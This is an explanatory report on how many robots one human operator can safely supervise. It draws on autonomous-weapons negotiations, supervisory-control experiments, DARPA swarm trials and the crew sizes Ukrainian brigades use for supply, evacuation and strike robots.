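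The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and the experts may recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, which 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

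### A maximum number of weapons per person

Neither the US directive nor the ICRC's position sets a maximum number of weapons that one person may supervise, and countries at the UN talks have not agreed on one. An army could give one operator ten armed robots and still claim that the operator exercises appropriate judgement over each.

A fixed limit would make that claim easier to challenge. Before a mission, a commander can check whether an operator has two robots or ten, but whether the operator's judgement was "appropriate" is hard to assess even afterwards. Armies short of soldiers will also be tempted to add another robot each time the last one caused no trouble.

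Too many robots can also turn approval into a formality. Suppose each robot proposes a target every two minutes during an attack, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. With two robots, checking takes half of the operator's time, and with four it takes all of it. With eight, a proposal arrives every 15 seconds, so the operator has to spend half as long on each check or leave half of the proposals unanswered. The disarmament group Article 36, in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), supports treating weapons that need only nominal human input as autonomous. Its argument applies well to the operator with eight robots, even though the software would record a human approval for every shot.

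The best argument against a fixed limit on how many armed robots one soldier supervises is that the right limit depends on the place. Four armed robots covering an empty riverbank may be easier to supervise than one in a village where people still live. A fixed limit would either waste soldiers on the riverbank or be dangerous in the village.

A limit on weapons per operator would also be easy to get around. An army could connect ten guns to one computer and call them a single system. Other countries would struggle to detect this, because a shelter with one operator looks the same from outside whether that person controls two guns or twenty. A low number doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In Uruzgan and Kabul, many people were assessing one target at a time and still misjudged it.

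It would make more sense to limit how many firing decisions an operator handles at once than how many robots the operator watches. An operator could watch several armed robots, but the software would allow only one engagement at a time and keep the other guns locked. The system could log how long the operator looked at each target before approving it, so that investigators could later find approvals made too quickly for a real review. These measures would not prevent a careful operator from misreading the video. And if attackers reached two robots at once, one gun would stay locked until a second operator took it over, so the unit would still need someone on standby.

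## Experiments with one operator and several robots

An armed robot in a firefight takes up its operator's whole attention. For robots that only travel and search, researchers have put one person in charge of anywhere from three to more than a hundred. The results depend on how much the robots could do alone. An operator who has to choose every robot's path runs out of time with far fewer robots than one who only has to say which building to search.

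### Four, eight and twelve robots that needed directions

In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (2009), Huadong Wang, Michael Lewis, Prasanna Velagapudi and colleagues had people from the University of Pittsburgh community use 4, 8 or 12 ground robots to search a simulated disaster site for victims. Participants doing the full task had to set each robot's path and turn its camera to look for victims.

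In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, operators performed better with eight robots than with four, but worse with twelve than with eight. Workload rose with each increase in team size. Each robot also contributed less as the team grew, so eight robots were less than twice as good as four. Wang and colleagues considered these results consistent with earlier studies that put the limit for direct human control at 8 to 12 robots.

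Other participants did only half of the job, so that the group could find out which half to give to software. Some only explored, while others only worked the cameras as the robots followed preset paths. The group later chose to automate path planning, which it considered the harder half. In that follow-up, 30 pairs of people each shared 24 simulated robots, or twelve per person. Pairs whose robots planned their own paths did better than pairs who set the paths by hand. Two people can divide the work, so this isn't a fair comparison with one person and twelve robots, but it suggests that much of the earlier difficulty came from navigation.

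The same laboratory tested whether operators need live video. With four robots, participants searched somewhat better with live video than with stored panoramas they could look at whenever they had time. But the panoramas seemed to ease the pressure of switching between robots. They would be a reasonable way to search a ruin, where the victims don't move, but not to watch for enemy drones.

### An assistant that makes mistakes

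A software assistant can plan routes for the operator, who then has to judge them. Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes of the US Army Research Laboratory tested one called RoboLeader, which coordinated a team of simulated ground robots and suggested new routes as the battlefield changed. They describe two of the experiments in *Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2012).

In the first experiment, RoboLeader made no mistakes. Participants managed four or eight robots while looking for targets in the robots' video. RoboLeader did some of the planning, but participants still had to watch the video themselves. The assistant shortened missions by about 13% but didn't help people find more targets. With eight robots, participants found fewer targets than with four, understood the situation less well and reported a higher workload.

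In the second experiment, RoboLeader was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Its mistakes were either false alarms or missed problems, and the type affected how well participants detected targets, edited routes and kept track of the situation. This makes sense because after a false alarm the operator has to check a route that was fine, whereas if the assistant tends to miss problems, the operator has to keep searching the map for them.

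Suppose an assistant proposes 20 route changes, each of which takes 15 seconds to check, and planning a route by hand takes 45 seconds. Planning all 20 by hand would take 15 minutes. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the operator spends five minutes checking and 90 seconds replacing two bad routes, for a total of six and a half minutes. If it is right 60% of the time, the operator has to replace eight routes, and the total rises to 11 minutes. That is still faster than planning by hand, but the operator has to catch every bad route. Accepting all 20 proposals without checking would save more time but send eight robots on bad routes.

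Operators can catch an assistant's bad suggestions more easily when they can see the reasoning behind them. In a 2016 experiment by Joseph Mercado, Chen, Barnes and colleagues, an assistant offered two plans for each mission with several uncrewed vehicles, and the one it recommended was wrong three times out of eight. Participants made better choices when the display showed more of the assistant's reasoning, and their workload and response times did not increase.

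In both RoboLeader experiments, participants with better spatial ability did better at tasks that required visual scanning. A limit based on a group's average may therefore be too high for some soldiers.

### Redirecting missiles in flight

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain described a simulation in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew themselves. The job involved no driving and no video. When an urgent target appeared, a participant had to decide which missile to redirect to it, while also doing other tasks.

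With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situational awareness. Cummings and Guerlain point out that air traffic controllers show a similar decline when they manage 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11. Their study is one source of the rule that operators should be busy no more than 70% of the time.

In the experiment with twelve missiles, the participants chose between options on a screen. They didn't have to free a vehicle stuck in mud or work out from a low camera whether a shadow was a ditch, as the operator of a ground robot might. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how many on-screen choices a person can keep up with, but weak evidence about how many robots a person can drive out of trouble.

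### One supervisor for a team underground

By the time of the Subterranean Challenge, which ended in September 2021, ground robots could explore without someone setting each path. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked teams to send robots through tunnels, caves and underground city spaces to find objects such as backpacks and mannequins, and awarded a point for each one they located to within five metres.

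DARPA allowed only one person per team to control the robots or see their data. The rule was meant to push teams towards greater autonomy, according to *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022). Teams had to enter with one supervisor for several robots, so their use of this ratio doesn't show that one supervisor was enough.

Kaufmann and colleagues worked on the entry from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which usually aimed to deploy four to six ground robots. The pit crew that set up the hardware for their supervisor had nine people at an earlier event and four at the final. Lifting one robot into place took at least two people. At the earlier event, one crew member also worked through paper checklists and told the supervisor what to do next.

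When the rules reduced the crew size, the team developed software called Copilot to take over the checklists. The first version reminded the supervisor of each task, but the supervisor still had to start most tasks, do parts of them by hand and confirm the result. The number of tasks grew in proportion to the number of robots, and the list became hard to use. Kaufmann and colleagues concluded that this approach "didn't scale well" and automated more of the tasks.

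A mission with four robots involved about 60 tasks during setup and deployment. If all 60 fell within the 30 minutes teams had for setup, one would come up every 30 seconds, or every 20 seconds with six robots. An extra robot can therefore add a lot of work before it has moved, though many of these tasks eventually ran without the supervisor. Each robot also had more than 30 sensor and status readings that the supervisor might need, or more than 180 for a team of six.

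Once the robots were underground, the supervisor often couldn't reach them. To deal with this, the University of Colorado's robots explored beyond radio range, shared maps when they met, and dropped radio relays to extend the network (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021, *Multi-Agent Autonomy*). The supervisor could stop a robot, give it a destination or call it home, but only while it was connected. At the early events, other teams had relied heavily on their supervisors to coordinate the robots.

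The team led by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tied for the highest score at the final, with 23 of 40 objects, and lost on the tie-breaker. Much of its supervisor's work was checking pictures. The robots' detection software raised many false alarms, as happens in surveillance rooms, and a team could submit only 45 reports for the 40 objects, so the supervisor reviewed every detection before sending it. To reduce this work, the team had each robot track its sightings and filter them, so that far fewer reached the supervisor.

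### What the supervisor added in 16 missions

The competition couldn't show how much the supervisors contributed, because every team had one. Robinson, Williams and colleagues tested this with CSIRO's system in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022). They first reviewed records of four hour-long cave runs, in which the operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, mostly to send them to new areas. The teams found 16 of 44 objects, including two that the operators spotted by inspecting the map.

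The researchers then ran twelve half-hour missions on an outdoor course in Brisbane with 16 hidden objects. An operator could redirect or drive the robots at any time in six missions, and the robots explored by themselves in the other six. Ten missions used three robots, and two used four. The operators were two experts, each with about 100 runs of experience.

| Measure | With a supervisor | Full autonomy |
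|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average time from detection to review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to submission | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

The supervisors drove the robots by hand for only about two minutes per mission. For 70% of the mission time, the supervisor assigned tasks or marked areas to search first, and the robots did the rest. This helped when the supervisor could tell where objects were likely to be. It also helped the supervised team get past a narrow gap where the autonomous robots got stuck. Supervised teams also went longer between emergency stops.

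The operators rated the mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could intervene. They also took about twice as long to submit a report after a robot detected something, probably because they were busy directing robots. The extra minute and three-quarters doesn't matter when the robot has found a mannequin, but it would be too long for a supply robot with a drone above it.

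The order of the missions may explain some of that delay. Each operator did the supervised mission first and then watched the autonomous robots search the same course. By then the operators had seen many of the objects, so they would have confirmed the pictures faster. This familiarity may also have raised the autonomous team's score, in which case the benefit of supervision was larger than the nine extra objects found.

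"Full autonomy" also involved people. An operator confirmed every detection, a safety observer with an emergency stop followed each robot, and the crew had placed radio relays around the course beforehand. The comparison is therefore between directing the robots and letting them choose where to go.

The supervisor's advantage also depended on the mission. In one pair of missions, the supervised team found 15 objects eleven and a half minutes sooner than the autonomous team, but in another the autonomous team found all 16 four minutes sooner. The supervisors in these missions were experts, whereas the novices in the tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues didn't improve the robot's exploration.

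A 2007 simulation by Jijun Wang and Michael Lewis supports the main result. It compared small robot teams that explored by themselves, teams that an operator controlled by hand, and teams that shared the work with an operator. The teams that shared the work found the most victims and searched the widest area. These robots were much less capable than CSIRO's, but they too did better when the operator could correct them without having to drive them.

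Adding a fourth robot on the Brisbane course increased the total distance travelled but hardly increased the ground covered. Three robots may have left little new ground for a fourth to cover, so this result doesn't show that four were too many for the operator. On supply runs, by contrast, a fourth robot can carry another load along the same road. It stops helping when the loaders can't keep up or the operator can't get to it in time.

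### Directing 100 robots with preset plays

The largest of these tests came from another DARPA programme, OFFSET, which held six field exercises from 2017 onwards. Its aim was to let small infantry units use large teams of drones and ground robots in cities (DARPA, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight*). Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied the people commanding one team's robots at the last exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. They conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

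The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw a three-dimensional model of the town with a symbol for each robot. The commander had a building searched by selecting it and choosing a "tactic" such as surveillance. Software picked nearby robots with suitable cameras and sent them the job. Each robot planned its own route, avoided obstacles and reported what it found. When they had finished, drones flew back by themselves and ground robots waited for their next job.

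Before a mission, the team also combined tactics into a multi-phase plan that the commander could start with a single signal. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments. On 16 November, one plan with eight tactics launched the first wave of vehicles within seconds.

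The number of commands in such a system depends much more on the number of jobs than on the number of robots. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, a 2018 survey, reports that in earlier research, when people used controls designed for whole groups, neither their workload nor the number of commands they gave changed significantly with the size of the swarm.

The plays stopped saving work when the commander had to choose individual vehicles. This was necessary when real and simulated robots were mixed, because the software might have launched a real drone next to the crew. One commander described being "red lined" while picking out safe vehicles one at a time. A commander with a hundred robots also had to steer a ground robot individually to get it within a couple of feet of a target, which was slow.

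### How many robots and how many people

Two commanders took turns. Both had helped develop the system for about four years and used it for several hours a week. Their results reflect that experience, and a newly trained soldier would probably manage less.

The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles, and the vehicles weren't all moving at once. On 16 November, the crew placed 91 real vehicles in the launch area, and 74 of them took off or drove away in the first 35 minutes. The crew then added 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the rest of the shift. Only ten of the 91 real vehicles were ground robots, so even in this study one person directed about ten real ground robots, alongside many more drones.

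Popular Science's *An inside look at how one person can control a swarm* reports that a single person directed 130 robots at the exercise. Adams and colleagues list no shift in which one person deployed that many real vehicles. The largest shift had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, but both commanders worked it together and deployed 110 of the 190. The magazine may have counted simulated vehicles or an earlier shift. Oregon State University gives a higher figure of up to 250 vehicles at once, which probably includes simulated ones too.

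IEEE Spectrum's description of people managing such a swarm "single-handedly" is true only of giving commands. Someone else ran the software that passed the commands to the robots. Other people laid out the vehicles, watched for danger in the field and changed the drones' batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. A team leader told the commander what to do next, and the researcher running the study relayed messages over a walkie-talkie. Both commanders said that talking to colleagues added to their workload.

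Another OFFSET team used similar robots but split the commander's job between two people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) lists five roles: a swarm commander, a swarm operator, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, a field operations officer and field support staff. The commander planned the mission but did not "directly command the swarm", which was the operator's job.

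### How often the commander was overloaded

Adams and colleagues estimated each commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload. The estimate combined five kinds of work: thinking, listening, speaking, moving and looking. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Software trained on an earlier experiment turned the measurements into scores. The commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes.

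Of 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts, 377 were in the overload range, which is 3.1%, or about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. The paper gives 3.19%, apparently because it divides by the number of normal estimates instead of the total. No estimate was low enough to count as too little work. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest spell lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds.

That spell had little to do with the size of the swarm. It came on 17 November, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles. The overload rate didn't follow the number of robots on other days either:

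| Shift | Vehicles | Commanders | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 1 | 9.5% |
| 11 November, 16:30 | 26 simulated | 1 | 0% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, later 30 simulated | 1 | 7.7% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real, later 50 simulated | 2 | 0% (one commander measured) |

The highest rate of overload occurred during a shift in a hotel conference room with 26 simulated vehicles. On 16 November, more than half of the overload occurred in the first 35 minutes, while important visitors were watching and the commander was hurrying to get blocked vehicles moving. The commander's activity at the time seems to have mattered more than the number of robots.

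The estimates have a serious weakness as evidence about watching robots, because the researchers never measured the commander's visual workload. They couldn't fit an eye tracker under the headset, so they used the average from a model of one person supervising a single drone. The visual part of the score was therefore the same whether the commander was studying a crowded map or resting.

This could make a large difference. If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, adding five points to all of them would put more than one in ten above the threshold, instead of one in 32. The estimates could also be too high, because stress raised the commanders' heart rates and made their physical workload look greater than it was. The noise meter also kept failing, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. The 3.1% suggests that the commanders were not overloaded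 most of the time, but it isn't precise enough to compare with another system.

### Directing a swarm without watching it

The robots observed their surroundings, and the commander saw symbols on a map but no video feeds. The team had tried live video at earlier exercises and found it "not very useful" outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was short and vehicles often lost contact. Indoors there was no connection at all.

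The robots in the exercise identified enemies, civilians and bombs by reading printed square codes that stood in for them. Outside the exercise, a robot would have to tell a farmer from a soldier and would sometimes get it wrong. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes could raise the commander's workload, and that even a few live video feeds would add to it.

The study also didn't measure how many stuck or lost robots the commanders failed to notice, or for how long, though it reports that the commanders completed their missions. Even perfect workload figures couldn't show that one person can look after 100 robots, because a commander who has forgotten about 20 of them may have a low workload.

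An incident on 17 November shows how much harder it was to monitor the swarm than to launch it. At 13:31, in gusty wind, the commander launched a plan for 81 real vehicles with one command, but the display wasn't receiving their positions. Drones of one older model began crashing almost immediately. Colleagues noticed and asked the commander to bring the rest home, but the commander couldn't start doing so until about 13:37, six minutes after the launch.

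A failed robot also mattered less in the exercise than it would at the front. The simulated enemies put large numbers of vehicles out of action on 16 November, but a person walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device and revived the drones, and the commander sent them out again. A swarm that can replace its losses doesn't need someone to save each robot, whereas a crew with four loaded supply robots does.

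### Newer tests

Nobody seems to have repeated the OFFSET study in the field with a larger group of commanders. The newer work is smaller and mostly simulated. FleetScape's designers consider five to ten drones practical, which is close to the old Pittsburgh range. The limit arose in Pittsburgh because participants had too many paths to set, and in FleetScape because pilots lost track of individual drones.

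*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment on the effects of changing the number of robots. The 34 participants watched a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour.

Adding or removing two drones between clips barely affected accuracy. When the number rose by eight, people made more mistakes than when they had been watching the larger number all along. After a small reduction, people tended to rate the work as at least as hard as when the previous clip had already shown the smaller number, so some strain from the larger number seems to have remained. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots a few at a time and making larger changes to clear the leftover strain.

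For a robot crew, that would mean handing over several robots at once when an operator needs relief. But the colleague who receives them would get the kind of sudden increase in workload that caused mistakes. The task was also very simple, and software would normally report a missing drone, so the experiment is better evidence about the effects of changes in workload than about how many robots one person can supervise.

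Some of the highest recent estimates come from calculations. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to help a single robot as it practised handling objects such as a test tube or a brush. If ten robots behaved the same way, one operator would be busy between 8.5% and 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. On the easiest task, it would take about 118 robots to keep one operator fully busy.

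The paper warns that these averages do not set an upper bound on simultaneous alerts or waiting times, and that nobody tested ten robots together. The proposal is still sensible for a laboratory, where a robot can pause safely until someone comes.

### Why the numbers differ so much

The main experiments are in order of how much the robots could do alone, roughly from least to most:

| Study | Task | What the robots did alone | Robots per person | Result |
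|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Search a simulated disaster site | Drove to points the operator set | 4, 8 or 12 | Better from 4 to 8, worse at 12; workload kept rising |
| Chen and Barnes | Find targets with simulated ground robots | Followed routes; an assistant suggested changes | 4 or 8 | Fewer targets found and higher workload with 8 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Redirect simulated missiles | Flew to their targets | 8, 12 or 16 | Performance and awareness worse at 16 |
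| Xu and colleagues | Inspect buildings with simulated drones | Flew inspection routes | 5, 10 or 15 | Lost track of individual drones from 10 |
| Robinson and colleagues | Search a real course | Explored, shared maps and reported objects | 3 or 4 | 90 objects with a supervisor, 81 without; higher workload |
| Adams and colleagues | Search a mock town | Divided up jobs and planned routes | Up to 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones | Overload in 3.1% of estimates |

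The robots column records how many robots each study used, so its rise over time doesn't mean that people became able to supervise more. Robinson and colleagues chose to test three or four robots, and their operators might have managed more. Adams and colleagues never compared small and large swarms under the same conditions, so nobody knows whether their commanders would have done better with 50 vehicles. Only the studies that varied the number of robots can show where adding more stopped helping, and the ones in the table did so in simulators.

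The older limits depend on the robots tested. Twelve were too many in 2009, when the operator had to set every path, and a robot that follows a road by itself removes much of that work. The supply robot that drove 93% of its 20-kilometre route in Ukraine would have needed far fewer directions than the Pittsburgh robots, but it had a recent scan of the road. On an unscanned road with a failing link, its operator could be giving directions every few metres, and the 2009 results would then be a better guide than those from Fort Campbell.

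## How many people and robots work together in practice

Experimenters can test how one person handles twelve robots, but a brigade has to choose a ratio that gets its supplies delivered. Ukrainian crews mostly use several people for each robot, while at robotaxi companies one person assists dozens of cars.

### Who takes part in a Ukrainian mission

On the supply run that CEPA followed with the 92nd Assault Brigade, at least three people worked on one robot. Ruslan took it towards the front by van and carried a shotgun to defend against drones. Vitalik then took control, with Serhii as co-pilot and navigator. Russian jamming often knocks out GPS, so the unit's operators navigate by trees, towers and roads, using video from a nearby Mavic, a small quadcopter. If someone else flew the Mavic, the crew had four people. That doesn't count the company commander or whoever spent the week or so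 it takes to adapt a robot for the front.

On this crew, one person steers and another navigates, because the driver has to watch the next few metres while the navigator compares the wider view with the map.

Training divides the work in a similar way. In the simulator at the Third Assault Brigade's ground-robot school, one person drives the robot and another flies the Mavic, the school's founder explains in Drone Industry's *Viktor Pavlov*. He says that a crew with a stable link can drive using only the front camera once it has scouted the route. An operator in the 33rd Mechanized Brigade, call sign "Sid", sees only the front camera's video and told Frontliner that he can't see what is in the sky. Working without a drone pilot frees one soldier for other work but removes the best chance of an early warning.

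Evacuations involve more people. When Kyiv Post visited the Third Assault Brigade in November 2025, the head of a casualty treatment point said that half a dozen or more parts of the brigade typically have to coordinate to plan one wounded soldier's evacuation. A drone always scouts the route first. Other drones often fly along to attack anyone who tries to ambush the robot, and a second ground robot sometimes carries jammers. In the control centre, a junior and a senior operator worked together on one robot that had got stuck, and they couldn't tell from the video what was holding it.

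Marta Khlivnushko, a staff member in the same brigade, watches more than 25 video feeds from ground robots and drones, far more than the nine that control-room guidance recommends for scenes with a lot of movement. With the fixed scan described earlier, she would have a 14% chance of seeing a five-second event, but nobody has measured what she actually misses. Her main job is to help the commander understand the situation, not to operate the robots.

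Pavlov writes that a unit also needs technicians, including fitters, welders, mechanics, electricians, software engineers and communications specialists. One person may do several of these jobs, and a workshop serves many robots, so the list doesn't give a number of people per robot.

Captain Oleksandr Yabchanka of the Da Vinci Wolves battalion said in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers* (July 2025), "So far, we haven’t reduced personnel, we’ve reduced risk." Crews may have become more efficient since, but the best-documented crews belong to experienced, well-financed brigades. Another Da Vinci Wolves commander told Euromaidan Press in 2026 that most brigades have no working specialised ground-robot unit.

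### Ten people for five robots

"Witcher", the officer who built the 32nd Mechanized Brigade's robot unit, told RBC-Ukraine in May 2026 that piloting five robots takes ten people, because pilots have to relieve one another to stay focused. That doesn't include the people who program and prepare the robots.

With two people per robot and half of them resting, about one pilot would be on duty for each robot. The exact ratio is unclear because Witcher describes a group of five in which one person plans and the others monitor. If the planner does no monitoring, four people may be watching five robots, which is still far from one soldier running five robots through the night.

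Operators need relief because the missions are long. Witcher says a full route takes between 4 and 18 hours, with stops to load and unload, and one evacuation took 12. War on the Rocks describes another evacuation of more than 12 hours near Pokrovsk in March 2026, during which a drone hit the robot and the crew briefly lost contact with it. Two people sharing an 18-hour route equally would each spend nine hours at the controls. The work is tiring even on shorter runs. An operator called "Hornet" has to watch the robot closely to avoid losing it as it travels at about 8 kilometres per hour in the dark, and Frontliner calls every night exhausting and tense.

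A pilot normally hands over to another pilot from the same team. Oleg Fedoryshyn, who heads research and design at the robot manufacturer DevDroid, says in TechRadar's *'UGVs are the new future of warfare'* that an operator 50 kilometres away can swap with a teammate, which makes it easier to control an area for 24 hours. Neither he nor Witcher says how long a turn lasts or how the next pilot learns what happened before taking over.

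Continuous cover also offsets much of the staffing saved by having one operator supervise several robots. Suppose one operator can supervise three armed robots and works an eight-hour shift. Covering the full day then takes three operators, so the advertised ratio of three robots to one operator becomes one to one, and the unit needs still more operators to cover leave.

The number of robots a unit owns can overstate how many one operator supervises at once. Sid's crew needs about four hours to charge one battery and wants several robots so that some can run while others charge or undergo repairs. An operator with three robots supervises only one while the other two are in the garage.

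### One operator for a whole fleet

John Hardie, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, told reporters in February 2026 that ground robots need constant attention because navigation remains difficult. He said their operators must also stay in frequent contact with the pilots of the drones overhead. According to Defense One's *Russians will surrender to robots. Russian robots won’t*, Ukraine aims to have one operator oversee fleets of ground and air robots.

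A small attack drone usually needs its own pilot too, but it can fly itself to a waypoint, circle there and reconnect after a short loss of signal. A ground robot moving on its own may drive into a crater or wrap a cable around its tracks. In RazomUA's *Ground Drone Operator at GUR*, a deputy commander in a military-intelligence unit says that operators must plot routes in real time and constantly account for enemy drones.

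Hardie's description still fits most missions, but less well than it did in February. In late November, Mukhina (2026) reported in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* that a robot had followed a previously scanned route for almost 20 kilometres. This was apparently the same run on which the Lava regiment's operator steered for only 1.4 kilometres. The software took over much of the steering, and the crew used the time this freed to protect the same robot by watching for mines and Russian drones.

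Captain Max Maslii, of a Ukrainian anti-aircraft missile brigade, expects operators eventually to work more like technicians, who would put drones in the right places, look after the systems that manage them and turn them on. That could allow large fleets, depending on how often a person still has to make a decision. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* describes a goal in which most processes are automatic but a human always makes the final decision to move, fire or detonate. One person could approve twenty departures in a few minutes if "move" means setting off on a mission, but twenty robots would quickly overwhelm them if it means every change of route under fire.

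### Five or six robots in one assault

Strike units use several robots in one operation. In the summer of 2025, the Third Assault Brigade sent four robots, each carrying more than 27 kilograms of explosives, against a position that infantry had twice failed to take. According to *Ukraine launches over 100 attacks on warfront using ground robots*, an AFP report carried by TAG24, the first robot blew up the entrance. When the second drove up and stopped outside, the surviving Russians wrote on a piece of cardboard that they were surrendering.

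The brigade's strike company, NC13, has since used larger groups. Its commander, Makar, says in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology* (Liuksikov, 2025) that the company has carried out offensive actions with up to five robots at once. In April 2026, a source in the company told AFP that full assaults used five or six explosive-carrying robots at once, along with others carrying weapons.

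These accounts don't include the number of operators, and it can't be worked out from the number of robots in an attack. If six explosive robots leave ten minutes apart and each takes 20 minutes to reach its target and explode, at most two are on the road at once. Two operators can therefore drive all six in 70 minutes, each driving one robot at a time. The company could truthfully report three robots per operator, although nobody supervised more than one at once. If all six have to arrive together and each needs its own driver, the same attack takes six operators.

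Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* describes NC13's operators sitting at screens, holding controllers and talking over Discord, while mechanics prepare robots in a workshop nearby. This resembles a group of drivers more than one person directing a fleet. The company's deputy commander, "Bar", said in September 2026 that Ukraine doesn't produce enough ground robots to send them in swarms as it does with aerial drones.

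Makar does claim that robots greatly reduce the number of soldiers needed. In Tucha (2026), *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, he says that destroying a dugout and its defenders could take up to eight people, and that his company sent two explosive robots instead. That comparison counts the infantry who no longer have to approach the dugout but leaves out the operators, drone pilots and mechanics, so it measures the danger avoided well but the staff saved poorly.

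The company's total of 6,000 people replaced is also hard to reproduce. The company reports more than 400 strikes over nine months. Even if each of 400 strikes had replaced eight soldiers, the total would be 3,200. The 6,000 figure may cover a longer period or count replaced soldiers differently.

Makar told Liuksikov that robots still need people to manage, maintain and modernise them, and that each type requires its own training. Someone who can drive a supply robot can't necessarily fire a machine gun through a remote turret, so a mixed group of robots may need more specialists than a group of identical ones.

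### The reported attack with 28 robots

A much larger attack may have taken place near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, in late October 2026. Russian sources claim that the Ukrainian 3rd Army Corps sent 28 ground robots against positions of Russia's 20th Army. By their count, 18 robots carried two anti-tank grenade launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives. They say Russian drones stopped the attack.

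Defence24 traces the footage to the pro-Russian blogger Yuri Podolyaka, who circulated it on 1 November. A Russian military channel published the description of the weapons four days later, and a Ukrainian website, citing Russian material, dated the battle to 28 October. As of 6 November, the Ukrainian command had not confirmed the attack. The exact location and the role of infantry and aerial drones were uncertain.

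Ukrainian reports differ in how far they accept the claims. Focus' *Без жодного піхотинця* (2026) attributes them to Russian sources and notes the lack of Ukrainian confirmation. Channel 24's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* presents the attack as fact and says that no Ukrainian infantry took part. It also names the Russian 144th Division as the target, while Podolyaka credited the footage to the 3rd. One account may have confused the two divisions, since both had fought in the area during Operation Vivaldi, the Ukrainian offensive that autumn (Ryan, 2026).

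An attack by a large group of robots is credible, since the same corps had used armed and explosive robots around Lyman in September. The number 28 is less certain, because it comes from the side that claims to have destroyed the robots, and that side has a reason to overstate it.

None of these outlets gives the number of operators. With one driver per robot, the attack would have needed 28 drivers. With two pilots per robot, as in the 32nd Brigade, it would have needed 56, including relief. If the robots went in four waves of seven, seven drivers might have been enough. Ukrainian forces also used dozens of ground robots and attack drones in an earlier battle, at Lyptsi in December 2024. Ryan notes that the vehicles there needed human operators, but the number can't be worked out from the size of the attack.

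### Rescue crews and the safe ratio

Ukrainian crews have much the same arrangement as the rescue teams that used small robots in collapsed buildings two decades earlier. In *Moonlight in Miami* (2004), Jennifer Burke, Robin Murphy and colleagues observed robot operators during a 16-hour disaster drill. The operators spent significantly more time finding out about the robot's condition and surroundings than driving it. They had trouble fitting the robot's view into their understanding of the site, and made up for it by talking to teammates.

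This helps explain why a second person is useful even though only one can hold the controller. One looks for a way past the rubble while the other asks what the robot's camera is showing. The junior and senior operators with the stuck robot in Ukraine did much the same.

Murphy and Burke later proposed a formula for planning a crew, in *The Safe Human-Robot Ratio* (2010):

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

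The formula has one person operating each vehicle, one using each payload, such as a camera or a weapon, and one extra person looking after safety. For a supply robot with a drone overhead, if the drone's camera is the only payload, it gives 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 people. That is about the size of the 92nd Brigade's crew, although the jobs differ.

If each robot's weapon system or explosive charge counts as one payload, the formula gives 28 + 28 + 1 = 57 people for the reported attack near Lyman. An army would probably use fewer, since a robot that only has to drive up and explode doesn't need a payload specialist the whole way. The formula is a cautious starting point based on field experience, not a measure of the most robots one person could handle. A unit that wants a smaller crew should first show that it works.

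### US Army vehicles and drone swarms

The US Army used a similarly large crew when it tested robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Soldiers in two modified Bradley fighting vehicles controlled four robots converted from old armoured personnel carriers. Each robot had two operators, one to drive and one to handle the sensors and the gun, so the four robots had eight operators in addition to the Bradleys' own crews.

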